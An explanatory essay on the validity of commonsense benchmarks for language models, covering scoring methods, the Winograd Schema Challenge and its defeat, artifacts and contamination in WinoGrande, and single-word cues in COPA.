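# Do Higher Scores on Commonsense Benchmarks Show Better Common Sense?

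## What a commonsense benchmark score is taken to show

Common sense reasoning means drawing conclusions about everyday objects, events and people from knowledge that most people share and rarely state. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) includes the question of whether the pin or the carrot ends up with a hole when someone sticks a pin into a carrot. Almost nobody has to think before answering, but the answer depends on knowing that pins are hard and thin, that carrots are softer, and that a hard point pierces a softer body. Readers rely on this kind of reasoning all the time. If a narrator sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out and reports that "it had a hole", readers immediately take "it" to mean the carrot.

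Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on fixed sets of such questions, called commonsense benchmarks. Models now score near the human level on many of these benchmarks, and people often take the rising scores as a sign of progress in commonsense reasoning.

The boundaries of common sense are unclear. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes common sense from knowledge that people get from reference works or experts, such as the capital of a country, and finds that most earlier work on the subject doesn't make this distinction. What counts as common sense also depends on the community. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark in more than 100 languages, includes questions about local foods and customs that a native speaker would find easy but a foreigner might not.

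### From a question to a score

The carrot question is easier to ask than to mark. "The carrot", "the vegetable" and "not the pin, obviously" are all correct, and no simple rule recognizes every correct wording. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the same models being tested. Most benchmark builders avoid the difficulty by offering a short list of options, exactly one of which counts as right. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) gives two further reasons why multiple choice became the standard for common sense: the early organized efforts used it, and so did a large funding program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency.

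Each item in the main part of Global PIQA has a prompt and two possible solutions. Writers were instructed to make the two solutions as similar as possible while leaving only one correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which it chooses the solution marked correct in the answer key.

Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction. It subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides the result by one minus the chance level, so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 on a two-option test and 0.67 on a four-option test. The usual upper reference point is a human baseline, the accuracy of people who answered the same items,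 although what that figure represents is disputed.

The number of items also affects how precise a score is. Global PIQA's main part has 100 items per language, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points in any one language. A ten-point gap between two such models is less than two standard errors of the difference, assuming their results are independent. With 10,000 items, the same gap would be much larger than sampling error would explain.

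Researchers also have to decide how much practice to allow. Many older benchmarks came with a large training set for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. Researchers then measured accuracy on held-back items from the same collection. In a zero-shot test, the model gets no examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt includes a handful of solved items (often five) before the question, and the model itself does not change. Biderman and colleagues point out that evaluators now test general-purpose models on many benchmarks that were designed for fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether this use is valid.

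Fine-tuned and zero-shot scores are different kinds of evidence. A fine-tuned model has been trained on items from the same writers and procedure as the test items, so its accuracy reflects common sense mixed with whatever regularities those items have. A zero-shot model has not been trained on such items, unless they were in its original training text, but it can fail because the layout of the task is unfamiliar.

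### Two ways of reading off an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Log-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly. The evaluator gives the model the question without the options, attaches each option in turn as a continuation, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

score(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

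The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Each additional token lowers the score, so raw scores favor short options. To correct for this, evaluators often divide the score by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, prescribes dividing by the number of characters for several commonsense benchmarks.

In a written choice, the evaluator shows the model the question and all the options, each with a letter, and the model writes the letter of its answer. A similar method compares only the probabilities of the letters. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it label scoring in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*.

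The two methods can disagree about the same model and the same item. Take an invented question: "You want your soup to be hot at lunchtime. Where do you put it after breakfast?" Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token, and that the model yields these numbers:

| Option | Words | Sum of log-probabilities | Per word | Per character | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
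| A. In the fridge | 3 | −3.0 | −1.00 | −0.231 | 0.08 |
| B. In a thermos flask with the lid screwed on | 9 | −9.5 | −1.06 | −0.226 | 0.90 |

The fridge has a much higher raw sum, mostly because the phrase is short. Averaging over words removes most of the gap, but the fridge still scores higher, so the model gets the item wrong. Dividing by characters instead would have put the flask slightly ahead, making the model's answer correct. The same model also gets the item right when it sees both options and writes a letter, in this case "B".

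*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) explains how such disagreements arise. The probability a model gives an answer depends on how common the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be right. "In the fridge" is a very common thing to write after a question about where to put food, so part of its score comes from that familiarity, and correcting for length does not remove that part.

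*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) adds that some questions make little sense when the options are shown one at a time. Whether "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" depends on whether the alternative is a lizard or a horse. People who take the test see all the options, so a log-likelihood score and a human baseline can in effect come from different tests. Borchmann therefore recommends showing the options in most cases, but regards log-likelihood scoring as natural for items that ask the model to continue a text or fill a gap.

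Written choice also has a weakness, since the model must connect each option to its letter. Robinson and colleagues treat this as a separate skill that some models lack. Evaluators often choose a method for practical reasons. Models not trained to follow instructions may not produce a usable letter, and the probabilities needed for log-likelihood scoring are unavailable for many commercial models. Two scores are comparable only if evaluators obtained them in the same way, and published reports do not always specify the method.

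### From ten points to more common sense

Suppose a developer reports that a new model scores 85% on a commonsense benchmark where its predecessor scored 75%, under identical conditions and on enough items to rule out noise. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) states that such a benchmark should let us infer that the model with the higher score is better at common sense reasoning. That inference depends on several conditions, most of which concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures.

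First, the items must require common sense. CommonsenseQA 2.0, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, contains the statement "Electrons are smaller than mesons", which Do and colleagues cite as a clear example of encyclopedic knowledge. A model that has learned more physics gains points on such items without any change in its common sense.

The answer key must also be right. Where the key is wrong, or where two options are equally good, accuracy measures only agreement with the key. If the key were wrong on 5% of the items, a flawless reasoner would score 95%, and at least part of a 98% score would come from something other than reasoning.

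Even when a benchmark's questions and answer key are sound, a model may choose the right option without using common sense. It may use a shortcut (also called an artifact), which is a pattern in a dataset that reveals the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. For example, if a benchmark's writers took more care over the correct options than the wrong ones, the correct option might nearly always be longer. A model that had learned this pattern could answer the soup question without knowing anything about soup. Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. If a teacher had posted the carrot question and its answer on a website, and a developer had later collected that page as training text, the model could reproduce the answer from memory. Both are failures of construct validity, because they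 can raise a model's score without improving its common sense.

Some of these faults matter less for a comparison than for a single score. A wrong answer key may lower both models' scores by about the same amount and leave the ten-point gap in place. A fault has to affect the two models differently to produce a false rise. Contamination can easily do this, because a newer model has usually trained on more and later text, and old test questions spread across the internet over time. Better handling of lettered options would have the same effect. Faults can also make a score too low, because a model may have the ability and still lose points on the format.

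The remaining condition is external validity, the degree to which a result on one test holds for other questions, formats and settings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. A sample chosen for convenience may represent that set badly. The usual threat to external validity is distribution shift, a difference between the questions a model was trained or tuned on and those it is tested on. A model fine-tuned on questions about kitchens might do very well on new questions about kitchens but poorly on questions about gardens, though a person would find both equally easy. Researchers who test only on held-back items from the same collection will not see this problem.

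Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on a separate task that needs the same ability. For a commonsense benchmark, that task might be following a recipe that leaves out the obvious steps. If models with higher scores follow such recipes better, the benchmark has some criterion validity for that purpose. Unlike external validity, criterion validity does not require the second task to resemble a quiz.

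### Validity belongs to the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should judge the validity of each claim based on a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. It follows the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support one claim well and another badly, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured.

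Their framework first distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion can be measured directly, such as accuracy on a certain kind of question. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning, that researchers can observe only through its effects. For the model with 85%, the most modest claim is that it answers most questions of this kind correctly. To support that claim, the benchmark's items must cover this kind of question, and the result must hold for new ones. A claim that the model will do better with incomplete recipes is about a different criterion, so it requires evidence that the score predicts performance there. Such evidence can be enough by itself, even if nobody can say exactly what the benchmark measures.

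Salaudeen and colleagues require the most evidence for claims about constructs, such as "the model has more common sense." Scores should rise and fall with other measures of common sense and be distinguishable from measures of other things, such as memory for facts. Ideally, researchers would also have an explicit map of how common sense relates to neighboring abilities and to observable performance, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no such map exists for AI systems. By this standard, a ten-point rise on a single benchmark, with no other evidence, is weak support for saying that a model has more common sense, though that is the claim people most often attach to it. A flawed benchmark can still support a narrower claim, so finding a flaw does not settle which claims should be dropped.

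Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts this view of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two co-authors argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the test itself, and that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. On that account, the validity of a commonsense benchmark depends mainly on how models arrive at their answers, and a good record of predicting other results would not be enough to make it valid.

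## The Winograd Schema Challenge

One of the best-known commonsense benchmarks consists entirely of questions about what a pronoun refers to, like the "it" in the carrot story. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that a machine has to invent personal details, such as a height and parents, to pass the Turing test, and that a chatbot can dodge hard questions by joking or changing the subject. Each question in their test has two possible answers, so a machine can't rely on invented details or evasion.

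Their standard example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings in both sentences. To choose between them, a reader apparently has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained a similar pair about a city council that refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared (or advocated) violence.

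### What makes a schema

A Winograd schema is a pair of such sentences, or twins. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions for a good one:

1. The twins are identical except for one or two words, such as "big" and "small".
2. Each twin contains two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
3. The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the twins.
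4. The meaning of the changed word does not rule out one of the nouns by itself. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or carcinogenic) fails this condition, since pills are never pregnant and women are never carcinogenic.
5. Word statistics do not give the answer away. If a race car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", the answer is too easy, because "race car" and "fast" often occur together in text. Levesque and colleagues used a delivery truck instead.
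6. Both twins sound natural, and people understand them at once, ideally without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

The twins are meant to defeat simple rules. For example, the rule "choose the nearest noun before the pronoun" always gives the suitcase for the trophy sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". "Choose the subject of the sentence" does no better. Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both twins, so it is right for exactly one of them. The designers planned to show each contestant one randomly chosen sentence from every pair, so such a rule would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

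The twins do not protect against a rule that uses the changed word. "Fast" is associated with the race car and "slow" with the school bus, so word association solves both twins. Only careful writing could keep such pairs out, and it was slow. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Many promising ideas failed. One began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and went on to call "them" either foolish or worthless. It failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The collection eventually reached 285 sentences, and researchers usually report results on the first 273.

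Levesque and colleagues expected people to score close to 100% and required nearly the same of a machine. They claimed only that a machine that succeeded would very probably be engaging in "behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They thought a system with explicitly coded knowledge of space, time, emotions and other everyday matters was most likely to succeed, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

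### Early warnings and the 2016 competition

Several researchers doubted from the start that success would mean what the designers hoped, and Kocijan and colleagues recorded their warnings in 2022. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in an email to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. He liked Winograd's sentence but saw it as one type of example among thousands. He wrote that a prize would motivate engineers to look for "clever tricks" that worked on this narrow type of problem, but would not lead anyone to take up the larger one.

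Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. (A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built the first system that did much better than chance.) In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on this test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz, who later helped organize the competition, was among those who suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

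For a while the test looked much harder than these warnings implied. In July 2016 the software company Nuance sponsored a competition with a prize of $25,000. To win, a system had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. The first round consisted of 60 pronoun problems that, unlike schemas, had no twins. Most came from published fiction and nonfiction, because such problems are easier to collect than schemas are to write. In one, from a children's book, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did".

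Six systems from four teams took part, as Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The best score was 48% in the original run and 58% after a correction for unexpected punctuation in the input files. Ortiz said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random answers would have scored 44%, which is below half because some problems, like the donkey's, have more than two candidates. On 60 questions, 58% is about two standard errors above that level, and it was the best of six attempts, so it is weak evidence of any skill. People did much better when Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tried out a larger pool of problems on 21 participants before the competition. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, they report that 91% of the participants' answers agreed with the intended ones.

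In 2016, no system qualified for the second round, which was to use real Winograd schemas, so the competition never tested any system on them. The organizers planned to repeat the competition in 2018 but never did.

### From 72.5% to 90.1%

General language models trained further on pronoun problems beat the test in 2019. In May, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reported 72.5% accuracy on the 273 sentences, almost nine points above the previous best they cite. They used BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in ordinary text, and fine-tuned it in two stages.

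For the first stage, a program searched Wikipedia for sentences in which the same noun occurs twice. It hid the second occurrence and offered the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. This produced 2.4 million rough imitations of a pronoun problem. The second stage used 1,322 problems that other researchers had modeled on Winograd schemas, with looser conditions. The team removed six of these because they also appeared in the test. Training raised the probability of the right noun and added a penalty whenever the wrong noun's probability came close to or exceeded it. In the test, the model's answer was the noun with the higher log-likelihood, averaged over tokens.

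Most of the improvement came from the small set of pronoun problems. BERT scored 61.9% both without fine-tuning and after the Wikipedia stage alone. The small set by itself raised the score to 71.4%, and adding the Wikipedia sentences brought only three more correct answers. Having twins in the training set also helped. When the team halved the small set, the final score was 70.3% if they kept complete pairs and 66.3% if they kept one sentence from each pair. Some of what the model learned from fine-tuning was therefore probably about how the test works.

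In November, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported a score of 90.1% on the challenge in their paper *WinoGrande*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on their own dataset, also called WinoGrande, which has about 40,000 crowd-written problems of the same general kind. They warned that the result should be "taken with a grain of salt", because it might show how common accidental clues are in such datasets.

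The table gives scores on the 273 sentences, as Kocijan and colleagues compiled them in 2022:

| Year | Language model | Training on similar problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Custom-built models | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Wikipedia sentences and about 1,300 pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

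In a 2015 study, people scored 92.1% on 143 schemas from the same collection. RoBERTa and GPT-3 both came close to that level, using very different methods. A score near 90% on 273 sentences has a standard error of almost two points, so these results do not show which model was better.

### Word association

The simplest explanation for the rise is that the sentences were less Google-proof than their writers had hoped. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) showed three people each pair of candidate nouns with only the clause that contained the pronoun. A sentence counted as associative if all three saw a strong association between the clause and one noun, and none with the other. In one example, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs but rarely trees,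 so a reader can answer without knowing about the storm.

The annotators found 37 such sentences, or 13.6% of the 273. The best version of GPT-2 in the study scored 91.9% on these and 65.7% on the rest, as one would expect of a system that relies on word association.

The 37 associative sentences have a limited effect on the overall score, however. A system that solved all of them by association and guessed at the others would score about 57%. Leaving them out lowers GPT-2's accuracy from 69.2% to 65.7%. It makes almost no difference for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande, which a later study found scored 89.7% with them and 89.5% without. The associative sentences helped the weaker systems of 2018, but they cannot explain a score of 90%. Subtler clues that the annotators did not notice might explain it.

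Trichelair and colleagues also tried swapping the two candidates. In 131 sentences, mostly about people, the names can be swapped and the sentence still makes sense, but the right answer changes. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap, and it changed its answer in only 63% of cases, where a perfect solver would always change it. Kocijan's system, which had scored 72.5% on the challenge, lost less accuracy but changed its answer in only 55% of cases.

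### Scoring the twins together

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to explain the rise in scores. It proposes three causes: the scoring was too lenient, the datasets still contained artifacts, and models had acquired knowledge and reasoning from large training sets of similar problems. The paper examines these by changing the scoring, the input and the training.

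Although schemas come in pairs, the usual score counts each sentence separately, so a model gets half the credit for a pair when it gives the same answer to both twins. Elazar and colleagues gave a point only when both answers were right. They credit this paired scoring of Winograd schemas to *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020), and later tests such as *The Model Says Walk* (2026) also rely on paired questions. For groups of any size, the general rule is that the group gets the score of its worst member:

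group score = min(score of sentence 1, score of sentence 2, …)

Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 sentences correctly, and the sentences form 100 pairs. If each of its 20 mistakes falls in a different pair, the model loses 20 pairs and its paired score is 80%. If the mistakes come two to a pair, it loses only 10 pairs and its paired score is 90%. In general, a model with a single-sentence accuracy of *a*, where *a* is at least one half, can have a paired score between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. Random guessing gets both sentences in a pair right with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. The nearest-noun rule gets 50% of single sentences right but no pairs.

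Elazar and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa system on WinoGrande and tested it on 272 of the original sentences, which form 136 pairs. It got 89.7% of the sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. Its 28 mistakes each fell in a different pair. Because the two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, the model chose the same noun twice in those 28 pairs, about a fifth of the total, even though the key word had changed.

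The ten-point drop is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks. If the model's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get 0.897 × 0.897, or about 80%, of the pairs right, which is almost exactly what it did. A person who gets 92% of sentences right would likewise drop to about 85% of pairs if their mistakes were random. A fair comparison therefore needs paired scores for people. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* provides some, for the original sentences and altered versions of them. People's paired accuracy stayed closer to their single-sentence accuracy than the models' did, so the arithmetic of scoring pairs doesn't fully explain the gap for those earlier models.

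### Removing parts of the sentence

To look for artifacts, Elazar and colleagues used partial-input tests, which remove so much of a question that no one could answer it properly. In one version they deleted both candidate nouns from the sentence, leaving, for example, "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between trophy and suitcase. If the questions had no artifacts, it should have done no better than chance.

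The table shows the percentage of pairs that the retrained RoBERTa system got right:

| Input | Original schemas | Without the associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 79.4 | 79.1 | 58.5 |
| Candidate nouns deleted | 40.4 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9 | 25.0 | 22.3 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Without the nouns, the model still beat chance by 15 points on the original schemas, so the sentences contain clues that a model can use. Removing the associative sentences eliminates only part of this advantage, and some of the rest may come from memorization. The trophy sentence, one of those the model solved from fragments, had appeared on several websites. At least two of these were in a web archive that probably supplied some of RoBERTa's training text.

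These results show that usable clues exist, but not how much the model relied on them when it had the whole sentence. There is reason to think they were not the main factor. Elazar and colleagues also trained a second version that chose answers using BERT-style word prediction instead of a new component. It did slightly better on full sentences, getting 80.9% of pairs right, but got only 29.8% with the nouns deleted and 22.3% with only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun. A model could evidently reach the same score with less help from the clues these two tests can detect.

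### Testing without training

The third explanation concerns the training set. Elazar and colleagues argue that training should teach a model the format of the test, and that its common sense should come from elsewhere, because no training set can cover all everyday facts. A large training set may teach the model some of the facts it is tested on as well as the format. In one original schema, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. WinoGrande's training set includes a sentence about a steel property that was harder than a wooden one. A model that learns from this sentence that steel is hard may solve the schema without knowing anything about other materials, such as styrofoam.

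Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models zero-shot, which required a new form of the task. The usual comparison of the two nouns is unfair when one has more tokens than the other. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the key word instead. The model had to decide whether "large" or "small" fits the gap in "because the trophy is too ___". In the twin sentence, "the brown suitcase" replaces "the trophy", and the right word changes from "large" to "small". They kept only pairs in which each key word was a single token.

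The new form seems to have made the task easier, if anything. After training on the same WinoGrande problems in both forms, RoBERTa got 65% of pairs right in the new form and 56% in the old.

The table gives the zero-shot results for the largest version of each model, as percentages. ALBERT is another relative of BERT.

| Model | Original schemas: sentences | Original schemas: pairs | WinoGrande: sentences | WinoGrande: pairs |
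|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.4 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| ALBERT | 78.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 20.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that all the models perform at chance when tested zero-shot, with paired scoring, on a dataset with few artifacts. Their conclusion holds only for WinoGrande. On the original schemas, ALBERT got more than twice as many pairs right as guessing would, and it still got 54.8% after the associative sentences were removed. Elazar and colleagues give more weight to WinoGrande because they found fewer artifacts in it. But they point out that many of its sentences are unnatural, which could lower the score of a model trained only on ordinary text.

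The models that scored below 25% mostly had a fixed preference for one of the two words, whichever noun came before it, so "random" is also not quite the right word for their scores. ALBERT's two WinoGrande scores imply that it got exactly one twin right in about 76% of pairs, by choosing the same word for both. Guessing would produce this result in half of the pairs.

Finally, Elazar and colleagues measured how performance on WinoGrande improves with more training examples. ALBERT solved 17% of pairs with no training and 53% after 2,000 examples, but another 14,000 examples added only 11 points. RoBERTa was still at 16% after 2,000 examples and reached 53% after 16,000. They took the slow growth as a sign that training on more problems is an inefficient way to acquire common sense, and that the models had little of it beforehand. ALBERT's early jump fits another explanation, which they mention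 but leave open. The model may already have had much of the relevant knowledge, and a small amount of training may have taught it to apply it to the task.

Of the three explanations, training has the strongest support. RoBERTa got 48% of the original pairs right without fine-tuning and 79% with it, although the two figures come from different forms of the task and somewhat different sets of sentences. That gap is much larger than the 37 associative sentences can explain. The training explanation does not apply to GPT-3, which got 88.3% of single sentences right without fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues call that result impressive and consistent with their view of how a model should acquire common sense, but note that GPT-3's training text included some of the test questions.

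### The designers' verdict

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that the challenge met its goals of being easy for people and easy to mark, but failed its third goal of being an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. It adds that Hofstadter and the other early critics were right. Kocijan wrote the paper with four others, including Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the challenge in 2012. The third, Levesque, was not a co-author.

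The designers' main explanation is that they had assumed a machine would have to solve the problem as people do. People seem to resolve "it" in the trophy sentence with knowledge about sizes and containers, so the designers took success as evidence of that knowledge. The same knowledge helps a person pack a box or follow a film in which someone packs one. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use that knowledge only to resolve pronouns. The schemas also cover common sense unevenly, because they were hard to write on a chosen topic. Only one deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and hardly any deal with crafts or farming.

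There is a good case that resolving pronouns this well was itself an advance. Researchers had worked on the problem since the 1970s, and the best system of 2016 did little better than guessing. The RoBERTa system of 2019 also scored 87.5% on pronoun problems from natural text, the kind used in the competition, so its ability was not confined to twin sentences. Kocijan and colleagues accept that such methods "do very well at pronoun disambiguation". The designers had also left the choice of method open in 2012, and in 2016 Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a winning program would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". The later verdict can therefore look like changing the standard after systems had met it.

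The reply successfully defends a narrower claim, that by 2019 a fine-tuned model could choose between two named candidates in a short English text about as well as people do. This is weaker evidence of how well models handle pronouns in general, which often refer to something the text never names, like the "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

As for common sense, the charge of changing the rules is only partly fair. The 2012 proposal said that its authors did not intend to provide training examples, and the test was meant for systems that could already resolve pronouns. A system trained on 40,000 similar problems is not the kind they had in mind, and for such systems the verdict seems right. It is less certain for GPT-3, which had no such training, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments in *Back to Square One* do not cover systems of that kind.

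All these results come from models from 2018 to 2020, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. Running the 273 sentences again would not help much, because they and their answers have been on the web for years. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and had not published them as of 2022. A high paired score on those would be better evidence than a perfect score on the old set.

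## COPA: answers predictable from single words

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA, tests common sense about causes and effects. It has 1,000 items, half for development and half for testing, as Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, explains. Each item consists of a premise, a question about its cause or its result, and two alternatives. The test-taker has to choose the more plausible one. For example:

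- **Premise:** The woman hummed to herself. What was the cause of this?
- **Alternative 1:** She was in a good mood.
- **Alternative 2:** She was nervous.

The intended answer is the good mood, although nervous people sometimes hum too.

*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024), by two of COPA's creators, describes how people wrote the items. For each item, the writer began with a clear cause and effect, then added a wrong alternative that was related to the premise but had no obvious causal link to it. This was meant to stop a system from just choosing the alternative whose words often occur near those of the premise. An item counted as valid only if two judges both chose the intended answer. Systems in a 2012 competition scored 60–65%, and by 2019 the best score was almost 85%.

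COPA lacks the balance of the Winograd challenge, whose twin sentences make each noun the right answer once. Each COPA alternative appears in only one item, where it is either right or wrong, so any word that the writers happened to use more often in right answers becomes a clue.

### How much one word gives away

Three quantities describe how useful a word is as a clue. Its applicability is the number of items in which it appears in only one option. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that option is correct. Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of items.

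Take an invented benchmark of 100 two-option items. The word "very" appears in just one option in 40 of them, and that option is right 28 times. Its coverage is 40% and its productivity is 28/40, or 70%. Now follow a simple rule: choose the option with "very" if only one has it, and otherwise toss a coin. The rule gets 28 of the 40 items right and, on average, 30 of the other 60. That makes 58%, without reading a single premise. In general:

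expected accuracy = ½ + coverage × (productivity − ½)

A word with a productivity below one half is just as useful, because the rule can avoid the option that contains it.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, counted such words in the 500 development items, which researchers use for training. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to perform mental tasks but was reacting to its handler's involuntary cues.) The table lists the five words with the highest coverage, and its last column applies the formula above to their counts.

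| Word | Items with the word in just one option | Productivity | Accuracy of a one-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 50.5% |

No single word helps much, and the imbalance for "a" is only about one and a half standard errors, so it might not recur in new items. But a model can combine many weak clues. If no two of these five words applied to the same item, a rule using all of them would reach about 57% accuracy on the items they were counted in, and rarer words such as "went" and "woman" would add to that.

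### Easy and hard items

To see how well a model could do with such clues, Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the premises. It scored 59.6% on the 500 test items, almost ten points above chance.

They trained this model three times from different random starting points. The 190 test items that it solved every time became the "easy" set, and the other 310 became the "hard" set. These labels are rough because a model can solve an item by luck, so some easy items probably contain no useful word. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa normally, with the premises, and compared their accuracy on the two sets. A model that ignored single-word clues should do about equally well on both sets if they are otherwise equally difficult.

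The team then removed the clues from the training data. For each of the 500 training items, they wrote a mirrored item with the same two alternatives and a new premise that made the other alternative right. "The woman hummed to herself" became "The woman trembled", and the answer changed to "She was nervous." In the resulting set of 1,000, called Balanced COPA, every alternative is right once and wrong once, so every word has a productivity of 50%. The mirrored items were slightly harder for people. The majority answer among crowdworkers was right for 97% of a sample of them, compared with 100% for the original items.

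The test items stayed the same throughout. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Training set | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original (500 items) | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced (500 items) | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | Balanced (1,000 items) | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | Original (500 items) | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (500 items) | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
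| RoBERTa | Balanced (1,000 items) | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT relied on the clues. After ordinary training it scored 12 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones, and this gap almost disappeared after training on the full balanced set. Its advantage over the best earlier system also came mostly from the easy items, where it was 8.6 points ahead, compared with 2.9 on the hard ones.

The evidence on RoBERTa is less certain, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The abstract says that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues, but the discussion of its 6.3-point gap mentions "some reliance". The best earlier system had an equally large gap, with 75.3% on easy items and 69.0% on hard ones. That system estimated causal links from word statistics in a large body of text and never trained on COPA, so it could not have learned COPA's clues. The easy items may therefore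 be somewhat easier, but RoBERTa's gap closed after balanced training, which suggests that the original training set caused at least part of it. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reports a similar pattern, with 90.5% on easy and 83.9% on hard items after ordinary training, and 90.0% and 88.1% after balanced training.

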